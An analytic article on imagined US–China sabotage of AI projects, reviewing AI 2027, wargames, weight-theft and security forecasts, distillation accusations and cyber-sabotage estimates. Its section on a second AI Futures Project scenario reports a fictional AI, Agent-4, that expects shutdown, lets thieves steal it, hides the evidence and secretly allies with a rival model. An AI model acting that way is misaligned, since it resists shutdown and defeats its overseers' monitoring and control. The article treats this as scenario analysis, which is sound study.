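# Sabotage between the United States and China in AI scenarios and wargames

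## The scenarios, the exercises and the premise they share

Nearly all the companies that build the most capable AI systems are American or Chinese, and officials in both countries increasingly treat their work as a matter of national security. Since 2025, forecasters, think tanks and game designers have described how one country might steal from, hack or bomb the other's leading AI project. The feared technology is usually either artificial general intelligence (AGI), which performs about as well as human experts at nearly all intellectual work, or superintelligence, which does far better than the best humans at all of it. Either might give its owner such a large advantage that the rival would rather attack than wait.

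Nobody can observe such a conflict yet, so these writers have to imagine one. They disagree about whether the victim could tell who attacked, what it would do next, and how much time the attacker would gain.

### The kinds of source

A scenario forecast is a dated narrative of how AI development could unfold, concrete enough for others to check and criticise. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, a mostly month-by-month story that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads this small American research group. He and his co-authors wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The scenario attracted interest partly because Kokotajlo had predicted the following five years in a 2021 essay. In *Introducing AI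 2027*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander judged that essay a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of what then happened, though he helped write *AI 2027* and is not a neutral judge.

Eli Lifland, who also co-wrote AI 2027, explained in AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team tried to give the likeliest answer on the big points, such as timing and government involvement. They then filled in details that they knew were individually improbable. Critics can therefore fairly judge the scenario on its pace of events, but less so on details such as the name of the power station.

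In a tabletop exercise, people play governments, companies or officials and decide how to respond to a situation that a facilitator describes. When the sides compete, it is also called a wargame. Intelligence Rising, designed by Shahar Avin of the University of Cambridge and colleagues, sets rival teams against each other, a format that shows how players respond to their opponents' moves. The Infinite Potential exercises, run by the American research institute RAND, simulate a cabinet meeting in which all the players act as the president's senior security advisers. The organisers script the enemy's move, and the discussion that follows shows how one government might reach a decision.

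A formal game model has players, options and payoffs instead of a story. The modeller looks for stable outcomes, in which neither player could do better by changing only its own choice. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* has two players, the United States and China, and begins with a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In that game a player does best by attacking a cooperative rival, next best when both cooperate, worse when both attack, and worst when it alone cooperates. Attacking is therefore the better choice whatever the other side does, so both players attack, although both would have done better by cooperating. In the RAND version, mutual cooperation brings the highest economic growth, but both players choose sabotage. Later versions add repeated rounds, "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might bring, and preemptive strikes.

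The result depends heavily on the options the modeller allows. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also has two states, but each can only race towards superintelligence or pause, so neither can sabotage the other. The authors look for the costs at which a state would pause out of self-interest.

### What counts as sabotage

Sabotage here means any covert or open act meant to slow, damage or disable a rival's AI project, by cyber or physical means. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND author, quotes a description of sabotage ranging from covert operations that degrade training runs to physical damage that disables AI infrastructure.

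Unlike sabotage, theft speeds up the thief's own side and need not slow the victim. The most valuable thing to steal is the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, because whoever holds them can run the model. In *AI 2027*, China steals an American model, and within weeks the American president responds with cyberattacks to sabotage the Chinese project.

Export controls are harder to classify because they deliberately slow a rival. In the AI Futures Project's account, they are one of the main reasons China holds only about 12% of the world's AI computing power in mid-2026. But a government that forbids its own firms to sell chips is withholding them without breaking into the rival's project or damaging it. The same is true of ordinary competition, such as outspending a rival or hiring away its researchers.

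### The premise, link by link

Most of these works lean on one chain of reasoning, and people have rejected every link in it.

The shared premise begins with AI that speeds up AI research. The AI Futures Project measures this with a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster research goes with AI help than with humans alone. At a multiplier of 1.5, a company makes as much progress in a week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier covers only algorithms, meaning better methods for turning computing power into capable AI. Algorithms account for about half of recent progress. The other half comes from adding computing power, which continues at its normal speed, so a multiplier of 10 speeds up overall progress only about fivefold.

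Measured speed-ups are far smaller and quite uncertain. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) cites an April 2026 survey in which staff at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimated that AI made their coding four times as fast on average. It also cites a study by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, which found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times. Employees probably overrate their tools, and METR thinks its own figures are too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Coding is also only one part of research, and faster programmers still have to wait for computing power to run their experiments.

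Malcolm Murray, an author of the International AI Safety Report, argued more broadly that a scenario like *AI 2027* would need AI with many more practical skills, and that real-world inertia will delay any complete change in society. He made these remarks to The Guardian, and the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 relayed them in *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*. His objection seems stronger against the later steps in the chain than against this first one, since software research happens mostly on computers.

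The lead then grows, because the leader's better AI lets it do research faster than the follower. Suppose the follower trails by $L$ months and does research at a fraction $r$ of the leader's speed. It needs $L/r$ months to reach the leader's current position, and by then it trails by $L/r$ months. At half the leader's speed, a two-month lag grows to four months, then eight.

Cyberattacks, or the fear of them, could break this link, and so could diminishing returns. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that AI may change how much expertise it takes to steal model weights, and that cyberattacks, or just the threat of them, can stop an advanced country from rushing ahead. The paper acknowledges that none of this is conclusive, because AI could also help defenders shut attackers out. The AI Futures Project itself describes how diminishing returns could set in. If human researchers would have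 hit hard limits after five to ten years, AIs working a hundred times faster would hit the same limits within about 18 to 37 days. The leader would then be stuck while the follower caught up.

The lead in AI then becomes military power. American officials in *AI 2027* wonder whether a six-month lead could leave an opponent blind and defenceless against cyberattack, and whether AI might undermine nuclear deterrence. Such an advantage is often called a decisive strategic advantage. The AI Futures Project expects the leading country to gain one by default, so that the race ends in war, a deal or "effective surrender".

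This is probably the most disputed link. *Against racing to AGI* holds that a decisive advantage is less likely than advocates of racing often suggest, and certainly not inevitable. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) considers whether AGI would alter the nuclear balance at all, or would mainly give more actors destructive capabilities. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) concludes that the effect on international relations is very hard to predict.

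A good deal hangs on it, as the mathematics of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes plain. That model compares the AGI race with a nuclear standoff. In the nuclear case, a first strike pays only if the prize is worth more than

$$V^* = \frac{I + (1-\pi)D}{\pi}$$

where $\pi$ is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, $D$ is the damage from retaliation if it does not, and $I$ is a cost that the attacker pays either way. If the strike works nine times in ten and $I$ is negligible, the prize has to exceed a ninth of $D$. Double the damage and the threshold doubles too, so fear of retaliation holds both sides back. For the AGI race the authors assume that the winner dominates in every domain, that the loser is left with roughly nothing, and that no retaliation is possible. $D$ then drops out of the threshold, and even the prospect of a terrible disaster gives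 neither side a reason to wait. Anyone who thinks that the loser would keep a working nuclear arsenal has no reason to accept that result.

If losing means submission, each side has a reason to slow the other down. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a world in which the threat of sabotage alone might keep AI progress slow, but only while states can monitor and disrupt each other's projects. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls its version of this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a RAND author, replies that the threat is not credible. Fear of losing can also be a reason to negotiate. In *AI 2027*, it gives China an interest in an arms control treaty, but Chinese overtures to American diplomats fail.

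### OpenBrain, DeepCent and the summer of 2027

*AI 2027* illustrates this chain with two fictional companies. OpenBrain, the American one, is three to nine months ahead of its domestic rivals. Its Chinese counterpart, DeepCent, stands in for firms such as DeepSeek, Tencent and Alibaba. OpenBrain numbers its models, and each one helps to build the next.

| Model | Date in the scenario | Ability | Progress multiplier |
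|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | Late 2025 to 2026 | Helps with coding and AI research | 1.5, later 2 |
| Agent-2 | January 2027 | Almost matches top human experts at research engineering | 3 |
| Agent-3 | March 2027 | Codes better than any human, quickly and cheaply | 4, rising to 10 by June |
| Agent-4 | September 2027 | Each copy does AI research better than any human | About 50 |

Agent-5 follows in the ending where OpenBrain keeps racing. China steals Agent-2 in February 2027, which lets DeepCent stay close to OpenBrain for as long as it does.

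In mid-2026 the Chinese government starts to consolidate the country's AI research around DeepCent. It builds a Centralized Development Zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, with a new data centre and secure housing for researchers, and sends more than 80% of its new chips there. By August 2027, according to the AI Futures Project's notes, the zone holds 60% of China's AI computing power, equivalent to about five million of Nvidia's H100 chips, and draws 4 gigawatts. A single site is easier to guard than many scattered ones, but it is also easier to find, and one successful attack on it would do China far more damage.

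August 2027 is when both governments grasp what is happening. The scenario puts the balance as follows:

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Share of world AI computing power | 70% across all companies, of which OpenBrain has 20% | 10% |
| Progress multiplier | 25 | 10 |
| Position | Ahead | Two months behind |

At a multiplier of 25, OpenBrain's two-month lead amounts to 50 months of ordinary algorithmic research, or a little over four years. DeepCent, at two-fifths of the speed, would need five months to cover the same ground, and if the multipliers held it would then be five months behind. China has also just lost its last spy inside OpenBrain and will have to train its own models from now on. Its leaders can see the gap widening and have fewer ways to close it, so an attack would tempt them most in August.

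### The forecast against events

The title of *AI 2027* misled many readers. When it was published, its authors considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, the mode of their forecast. Their medians, the dates by which they gave AGI even odds, were later because the forecast had a long tail of slower outcomes. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives the April 2025 medians as 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland. By January 2026 these had moved to December 2030 and January 2035. Several newspapers compared the old mode with newer medians and so overstated how much later the forecasts had become.

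The forecasts then shifted back toward earlier dates. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median estimate for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The term refers to the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's predicted pace. By August, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, by Lifland and colleagues, put it at roughly 70 to 90%. Some of that rise may come from dropping several older predictions from the count, and both estimates come from people grading their own work. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

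A separate calculation, based on Kokotajlo's median guesses, gives a later date, the spring of 2028. Those guesses are that AI now doubles the speed of coding, that the speed-up minus 1 doubles every five months, and that a twentyfold speed-up would amount to an automated coder. The speed-up minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. Both dates assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it.

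The August grading of the scenario's predictions about China is mixed. The gap between the best American and Chinese models was about seven months, compared with six in the scenario, and 12% still looked like a reasonable guess for China's share of computing power. But Beijing had apparently not merged its AI projects, which the scenario had it doing in mid-2026. The graders, who say they are not China experts, think they would probably have heard if it had. American AI development also looks less concentrated than in the scenario. In February Lifland and Kokotajlo put the leading American companies zero to two months apart, while the scenario had them three to nine months apart. If that estimate is right, an attacker who disabled only the leading company would leave another at most two months behind it. And if China's projects are still separate, the United States may have no single main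 Chinese AI site to attack.

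## Theft of model weights and research secrets

If several American companies have similarly capable models, an attacker gains little by disabling one company but a lot by stealing from it, because the thief needs only one good model. This is part of why theft comes so early in the scenarios. A copied model can close a technical gap almost at once, without visible violence, and the owner can't take the copy back. Governments also spy on foreign companies already, so a scenario writer doesn't have to imagine a leader doing something unprecedented.

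### Weights and secrets

A thief who steals a model's weights gets a finished model but learns little about how to build the next one. That knowledge is in the company's algorithmic secrets, meaning the ideas, code and experimental results behind its training methods. Stolen secrets take longer to become useful, because the thief still has to train a model with them, but they can improve every model the thief trains afterward.

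Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, estimates in its security supplement, *Security Forecast* (2025), that stealing a leading model's weights means moving about 2 terabytes of data a month, while stealing the secrets takes about 1 kilobyte a month, or roughly half a page of text. He gets the smaller figure by imagining a ranking of everything useful that a company learned in the past month and counting the theft as a success if a tenth of the top 10 kilobytes leaks. Dean calls the difference between the two amounts millionfold, but by his own figures it is about two billionfold.

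Research secrets are harder to guard than weights, and size is only one reason. Weights are stored in a few data centres, and defenders have a chance to notice and block the transfer of terabytes out of them. About 1,000 employees know the secrets, and many could write them down from memory. An employee who joins a competitor takes some of them along without copying a file. Dean thinks even a fairly amateur attempt might have obtained important insights from an American AI company in early 2025.

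Weights don't necessarily get harder to steal as AI improves. Dean projects that the largest models will grow from 2 terabytes at the end of 2024 to 10 in April 2027, then shrink to 5 by December 2027 because AI researchers find ways to get the same ability from a smaller model.

### The theft of Agent-2

In *AI 2027*, Chinese intelligence agencies believe in mid-2026 that they can steal OpenBrain's weights with help from their spies, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security. China's leaders therefore have to decide whether to steal Agent-1 now or wait for a better model.

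The scenario's estimates favour waiting to steal Agent-2 over stealing Agent-1. The AI Futures Project estimates that Agent-1's weights would speed up Chinese research by nearly 50%, while Agent-2 triples the speed of OpenBrain's. Agent-2 therefore adds about four times as much speed to unaided research, so China does better by waiting unless the delay would cut its chance of success by more than three-quarters. This calculation is crude because it ignores the months in which China could already have been using Agent-1. Waiting also carries the risk of acting too late, as Russia does when it also tries to steal Agent-2 and fails.

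In AI 2027, OpenBrain finishes an early version of Agent-2 in January 2027 and keeps it from the public. Kokotajlo and Lifland write in the scenario's notes that 200 of the company's researchers and 50 government officials know what the model can do. Several people in the project are spies, often because China has coerced them, for example through family members who live there. In February OpenBrain shows the model to the US government, and the President adds security requirements to the company's defence contract. China's leaders order the theft of the model's weights before the new requirements can help. OpenBrain detects the theft almost immediately, and the President retaliates with cyberattacks while both countries move forces around Taiwan.

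China was about six months behind before the theft and now has nearly the same model as OpenBrain, but it can't steal the chips. OpenBrain has twice DeepCent's computing power, and DeepCent's chips are worse on average and of many different types, which makes them hard to connect efficiently. Agent-2 is good at solving the connection problem, and within about a month DeepCent uses its chips almost as efficiently as the Americans use theirs, though it still has less computing power.

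Dean's progress multipliers show how the benefit fades:

| | December 2026 | April 2027 | August 2027 | December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain's multiplier | 2 | 5 | 25 | 1,000 |
| DeepCent's multiplier | 1.5 | 4 | 10 | 200 |
| DeepCent's as a share of OpenBrain's | 75% | 80% | 40% | 20% |

DeepCent roughly keeps pace with OpenBrain in the spring. By August, according to the AI Futures Project, it moves at half OpenBrain's speed, mainly because it lacks computing power. (The multipliers put it slightly lower, at two-fifths.) At that rate, its two-month lag grows back to five months by early 2028, close to the six-month lag it had in 2026. On these numbers, the theft keeps China closer than it otherwise would have been for a little under a year. Even that may overstate the benefit, because AI research is so much faster by then that a five-month lag covers far more progress than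 the six-month lag did.

The aftermath supports Dean's distinction. OpenBrain quickly makes its weights much safer by closing many of its data centres' outside connections, so that a similar theft would take more than three months. Kokotajlo and Lifland concede that this wouldn't guarantee safety against a billion-dollar operation. The secrets keep leaking for another six months. One last spy, who isn't Chinese, passes on the design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4 before the government wiretaps employees and catches the spy in August. The notes list three possible motives: blackmail, sympathy with the Chinese Communist Party, or a mistaken belief that the secrets are going to some other country.

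### A second scenario with more companies

*AI 2027* assumes that one American company is far ahead, while AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives OpenBrain two American competitors, each only a month behind. China trails by more than six months, has spies in all three companies, and again steals Agent-2. The White House sends military and intelligence staff to guard all three. The companies comply but still put progress first, since any company that slows down loses to the other two.

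In the autumn China steals Agent-4 as well, this time with the AI's help. Agent-4's goals conflict with those of its makers, and it expects OpenBrain to shut it down. Because it does much of OpenBrain's cybersecurity work, it can let the next Chinese attempt succeed and then hide the evidence. OpenBrain doesn't notice, and the thieves don't know they had help. At DeepCent, Agent-4 secretly joins forces with the Chinese model, and by early November China is ahead for the first time. American intelligence sees China's sudden improvement but doesn't know the cause. The United States narrowly regains the lead by December, after the President has most of OpenBrain's computing power sold to a competitor.

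China gains more from theft here than in the original story, because it gets the world's best model just before the Americans shut down their own copies. But the stolen AI isn't loyal to China either. The weak point is also different, since more guards and fewer network connections do little good if the system monitoring the network deliberately lets the thief in.

The same group published both stories, and the second deliberately keeps most of the first one's assumptions, so theft succeeding in both isn't independent evidence that it would succeed in reality.

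### How well the companies would guard their models

Those assumptions include a forecast of security, which Dean measures on RAND's five-level scale. A company's level depends on the strongest attacker it can reliably keep out. Dean takes "reliably" to mean a 95% chance, and for weights he asks whether the attacker could steal them within two months.

At level 3, a company can stop a major criminal group or a malicious insider, with a budget of up to $1 million and about ten experienced professionals. At level 4, it can stop a normal operation by a capable state, with $10 million and about 100 people. At level 5, it can stop a top-priority operation by one of the world's strongest states, which might spend $1 billion over several years and employ 1,000 people.

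| | Dec 2024 | Dec 2025 | Dec 2026 | Apr 2027 | Aug 2027 | Dec 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain, weights | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| DeepCent, weights | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| OpenBrain, secrets | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| DeepCent, secrets | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| OpenBrain staff with access to key secrets | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 300 | 200 | 100 |
| Of these, leaking to China | 5 | 10 | 20 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
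| DeepCent staff with access to key secrets | 200 | 1,000 | 400 | 300 | 200 | 100 |
| Of these, leaking to the United States | 0 | 10 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In February 2027, then, OpenBrain can resist an attack that costs $1 million, and China could spend up to a thousand times that. If those levels are right, the theft of Agent-2 is hardly surprising. The scenario's plausibility on this point depends on whether a real company would still be at level 3 when its models became as valuable as Agent-2.

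Dean gives several reasons to think so. Researchers work faster when many of them can handle the weights, so tighter security slows the company's daily work. He also expects raising security from level 3 to level 5 to take about 12 months, even as a top government priority. In his forecast, China reaches level 5 a few months sooner because it has gathered its researchers and chips in one place and fears American cyberattacks.

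Dean estimated the starting levels as an outsider, judging from the companies' size and habits without an audit. He put OpenAI and Anthropic at level 2 in December 2024 and thought Google might be at level 3. His later dates are even less certain. For example, his table puts OpenBrain's secrets at level 5 in December 2027, but his text gives the date as 2028.

### What the polls can support

Dean relied partly on two polls of people who attended AI security events. The first was taken at a workshop in Berkeley in November 2024, where 27 of 30 participants answered. Of these, 21 (78%) agreed that a state would "most likely" steal the weights of a frontier model (one of the most advanced) from an American company before 2030. Four were neutral and two disagreed.

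Seventeen of the same people thought that no AI company would protect its weights to level 5 without legal pressure and government help. Fifteen disagreed that the government could get a whole frontier project to level 5 in under six months, even with a budget of more than $100 billion.

The 78% is the share of participants who thought such a theft likely, not the probability they gave it. The statement covered theft by any state in any year up to 2030, so it is much weaker than the scenario's claim about China in early 2027. With only 27 participants, the true share among security experts could easily lie anywhere between 60% and 90%, even if the sample had been random. It wasn't random, and people who give up a day for a workshop on AI security probably worry about theft more than their colleagues do.

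The second poll, held over Zoom in January 2025, had only ten participants and a 90% response rate, so some of its figures may be based on nine answers. Participants considered a government project with 200 top AI researchers, carefully chosen to keep spies out. On average, they gave a 51% chance that an American project would still contain at least one foreign spy or coerced person, and a 32% chance that a Chinese one would.

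These figures imply quite a low rate of spying per person. If each of $n$ researchers is compromised with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one spy is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

The chance of at least one spy among 200 researchers is 51% if $p$ is about 0.36%, or one person in 280. At the same rate, a project with 2,000 people would almost certainly contain a spy, while one with 100 people would have a 30% chance. This is why Dean has both companies sharply cut the number of people with access in 2027, once AI can do most of their work. Real spies aren't spread at random, since intelligence services pick their targets.

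Dean's own assumption is somewhat more pessimistic. He starts with a rate of about 0.5% and assumes it rises to 1% in 2026. He says the starting rate roughly matches the share of spies among the 1,000 most important people in the Manhattan Project. This historical comparison is probably better evidence than the poll, though it is a single case from the 1940s.

### Copying in 2025 and 2026

The main public accusations of these two years concern distillation, which is milder than the theft of Agent-2. Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of a stronger one. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is about Chinese companies distilling American models against the owners' terms of service. This gives them a great many answers from the model but not its weights, so they still have to train a model of their own on their own chips.

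Anthropic made one of the most specific accusations in February 2026, when it claimed that DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI had together created more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. OpenAI sent Congress a similar complaint about DeepSeek the same month. In April, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote in a memo of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", TechRadar's *We will be taking action to protect American innovation* reported. The article's summary says the United States accused China of stealing AI models, but the memo passage it quotes is about distillation.

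NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), published in September, adds Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies Anthropic had named. It accuses the six of extracting billions of tokens, the small chunks of text that AI models read and write, since at least late 2024. The extraction evidently continued despite complaints. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026.

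The accusers all have an interest in the matter, and American companies' conduct is also open to criticism. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* notes that Elon Musk admitted in court that his company xAI had trained models on OpenAI's outputs. Still, the companies and the agencies describe much the same behaviour, so it seems safe to conclude that Chinese AI companies want American capabilities and will break the rules to get them.

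None of these accusations involves stolen weights, so they fall far short of the theft of Agent-2. The agencies think that the Chinese government was probably aware of the copying, whereas in the scenario the order comes from the top. The copiers received the tokens as customers, and a billion tokens, at about four characters each, come to about 4 gigabytes, a thousandth of the size that Dean gives for a frontier model at the end of 2025. The copiers' success shows that the companies are bad at checking who their customers are, but it is weak evidence of whether anyone could get the weights out of a data centre, or whether the companies have moved beyond the level 2 that Dean assigned them.

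### Is theft still worth the trouble?

Copying might make theft unnecessary. ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) reports the agencies' claims that copying has narrowed the performance gap, cut the costs of research and computing power, and made development times "significantly shorter", which could mean a few weeks or half a year. But Lifland and his colleagues still put China about seven months behind in August 2026, after almost two years of copying. A copier can't begin until the stronger model is available to customers, and must then do its own training, so copying alone will always leave it some way behind.

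Open-weight models, which anyone can download, similarly reduce the value of theft. A thief gains only the stolen model's advantage over the best free one. If free models are only a few months behind, a country without a serious AI project of its own has little reason to risk a major operation. The United States has little to gain by stealing weights that Chinese companies release publicly.

But open models also weaken defences. Dean expected American companies to put less effort into security in 2025, partly because DeepSeek had narrowed the gap in capability between free models and theirs. Theft might then be easier but less valuable.

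Whether China could use a free model from seven months ago in place of the latest one depends on how fast AI research is moving. At a progress multiplier of 25, seven months of progress equals more than 14 years of algorithmic research at the ordinary pace, so the older model would be no substitute.

Whether companies sell their best models also matters. OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 to itself, so DeepCent has no outputs to copy and can only steal the model. Anthropic has already done something similar on a small scale. It restricts Mythos, its strongest model for cybersecurity, to members of Project Glasswing, and offers the public Fable, which has some of the same abilities. Engadget reports that the agencies accuse Moonshot of using data from Fable to train its Kimi K3 model. If American companies hold back more of their best models, rivals will gain less from copying outputs and have more reason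 to steal the weights.

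## Covert cyber sabotage and the time it gains

In *AI 2027*, both governments spend months trying to slow each other down by hacking before the Pentagon draws up a plan for physical attacks on Chinese data centres. Hacking is cheaper than bombing and easier to deny, but it may achieve very little. By the scenario's own figures, the United States gains about one month by the end of 2027, nearly all of it in the autumn, and the gap between American and Chinese hacking AIs in 2026 looks too small to produce even that.

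### Why hidden damage can last longer

The scenarios describe the attacks only in outline. A saboteur might poison a rival's training data by secretly adding examples that make the resulting model worse. It might plant a lasting fault in the software researchers use, so that their experiments give misleading results. Or it might interrupt a training run, the long computation that produces a model. Dean expects some minor data poisoning in 2026 and serious attacks only in 2027, especially after China steals Agent-2.

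At first both sides care most about staying hidden, because an undetected bug can delay the victim's research for weeks or months. Secrecy also makes it harder for the victim to know whom to blame. Later they worry less about discovery because relations are already bad.

When an attack shuts down a data centre, the owner knows at once and starts repairs, but a hidden fault goes unrepaired until someone finds it, and meanwhile other work comes to depend on it. If a hidden fault wasted a tenth of a project's effort for three months, the project would lose about nine days of work, more than if an open attack shut it down completely for five days. The researchers would then still have to find the fault and work out which of their results they could trust.

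But secrecy also limits the damage. AI experiments often fail for innocent reasons, which gives a saboteur some cover. If a project suddenly lost half its speed, though, its researchers would look for the cause, so covert sabotage probably has to be mild to last.

Both kinds of damage appear in *Red Kraken*, an account of a July 2026 tabletop exercise by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Members of two congressional committees played the United States in a crisis over Taiwan in 2027. An AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played China. Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets and won a target if it had three more tokens there than its opponent. The agent first disrupted West Coast ports for about three to five days. By its third move, it was targeting the AI software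 that forecasts demand and schedules cargo, and corrupting the data that people used to make decisions.

CSIS measured the agent's success mainly by the time China gained rather than by permanent damage, and time gained is also the right measure for an AI race. But the exercise is weak evidence that hidden damage works better. Its targets were transport networks instead of AI companies, the three to five days came from a game, and the agent attacked the cargo software when the American team had left it undefended.

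### The attacks of February 2027

When the President orders cyberattacks on DeepCent in retaliation for the theft of Agent-2, the Americans seem to be in a strong position. OpenBrain has just shown officials that Agent-2 is only a little worse than the best human hackers. Thousands of copies can search for weaknesses at once and exploit them faster than defenders can respond. The Department of Defense considers this a critical advantage.

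The attacks nevertheless fail to do serious, immediate damage. By February, according to the AI Futures Project, 40% of China's AI computing power is in the zone at Tianwan. The zone is air-gapped, meaning it has no external network connections, and its teams and systems are separated from one another. An attacker therefore needs a person or a piece of equipment to carry the attack inside, and even then reaches only one compartment.

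That still leaves 60% of China's AI computing power outside the zone, and the scenario doesn't explain why the attackers couldn't do more harm there. They may have done some, since the scenario rules out only damage that is both serious and immediate, and Dean's estimate of a 3% slowdown in April allows for a few lasting faults. China has also just acquired Agent-2, so it can use the same model to look for weaknesses in its own defences.

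The threat of attack also hinders China's project. In August 2027 China still excludes chips at poorly secured sites from the joint project because it fears American hackers. Moving researchers to a guarded compound and cutting them off from one another presumably slows their work too. Dean thinks that without such extreme precautions, American attacks would have driven the Chinese project completely underground by mid-2027. His slowdown rates seem to leave out the effects of these precautions, so they may understate how much the threat of sabotage hinders China.

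### What the slowdown rates add up to

Dean's slowdown rate is the share of a rival's progress multiplier that sabotage removes. He links it to the hacking horizon, which is the time a top five-person team would need for hacking tasks of which an AI solves half. For 2024 and 2025 he puts the slowdown below 1% on both sides. After that his estimates are as follows, with the ratio in the last row worked out from the two rows above it:

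| | Dec 2026 | Apr 2027 | Aug 2027 | Dec 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain slows DeepCent by | 2% | 3% | 10% | 40% |
| DeepCent slows OpenBrain by | 1% | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| OpenBrain's hacking horizon | 5 hours | 24 hours | 400 hours | 200,000 hours |
| DeepCent's hacking horizon | 2 hours | 10 hours | 100 hours | 4,000 hours |
| OpenBrain's horizon divided by DeepCent's | 2.5 | 2.4 | 4 | 50 |

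A project that loses a share $s$ of its speed for $T$ months loses about $s \times T$ months of work. If the rates rise in a straight line between the dates in the table, DeepCent's loss from April to December, in months, is

$$4 \times \frac{0.03+0.10}{2} + 4 \times \frac{0.10+0.40}{2} = 0.26 + 1.00 = 1.26$$

The same calculation for OpenBrain gives 0.26 months, or about eight days. Sabotage therefore adds roughly one month to the two-month lead the United States holds in August.

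Even one month matters, because at Agent-4's multiplier of 50, OpenBrain does about four years' worth of ordinary algorithmic research in that time. If OpenBrain wanted to pause and check whether Agent-4 was safe, an extra month would be a large part of the time it had to do so.

But most of that month comes too late to help. By August, sabotage has added only about five days to the lead. By October, when OpenBrain and the government argue over whether to stop using Agent-4, it has added a little under two weeks.

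The estimate also depends on the slowdown assumed for the months between Dean's dates. If the slowdown grows by a constant percentage each month instead of in a straight line, DeepCent loses about 1.1 months. Dean defines the rate as applying "from one period to the next", which could mean that the December figure covers the whole period since August. DeepCent would then lose 2 months. None of these estimates includes compounding, in which research lost in May also delays the AI that would have sped up research in June.

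Sabotage explains little of why DeepCent falls behind in the first place. Dean's multipliers already include its effects. Without sabotage, DeepCent's multiplier in August would be about 11.1 instead of 10, and OpenBrain's about 25.8 instead of 25. DeepCent would then work at 43% of OpenBrain's speed instead of 40%, and would need about 4.6 months instead of 5 to do two months of OpenBrain's work. American computing power and better models account for almost all of the difference in speed. Hacking matters much only in December, when it cuts DeepCent's relative speed from about 32% to 20%.

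One of Dean's footnotes contradicts his table. In the footnote, China has slowed OpenBrain's multiplier by 10% in August 2027, to 25 instead of 27.78, but the table puts that month's slowdown at only 3%. The table's 10% figure is for the American effect on China, so Dean most likely took the example from the wrong row. If the footnote were right, OpenBrain would lose about half a month between April and December instead of a quarter of a month, and the net American gain would shrink to about three weeks.

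### The poll behind the rates

The rates draw on the smaller of Dean's two polls, which had ten participants. He asked them to imagine that China and the United States were sabotaging each other's AI development and that China's AI had a hacking horizon of one day. They then estimated how long the American AI's horizon would have to be for the United States to gain at least one extra month of lead within three months. Their combined estimate was 23.2 days, about 23 times China's horizon.

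A month gained in three is a slowdown of about a third. OpenBrain's advantage is 4 in August and 50 in December, so it passes 23 in the autumn. The December rates also fit, because OpenBrain gains 1.05 months in three if it slows DeepCent by 40% and is itself slowed by 5%. But Dean used the poll to set the rates, so their agreement doesn't make either more likely to be right.

The poll is weak evidence. Nobody has seen two countries sabotage each other's AI projects with AI hackers, so the participants had no cases to reason from, and Dean reads their answer loosely, as an advantage of 10 to 50 times. The question also fixed China's horizon at one day, roughly DeepCent's level in April 2027. By December, DeepCent's AI can do hacking tasks that would take a top team about two years of ordinary working weeks, and OpenBrain's can do tasks that would take a century. A ratio of 23 might mean something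 quite different at that level, because a defender with an AI that good may have few vulnerabilities left for an attacker to find.

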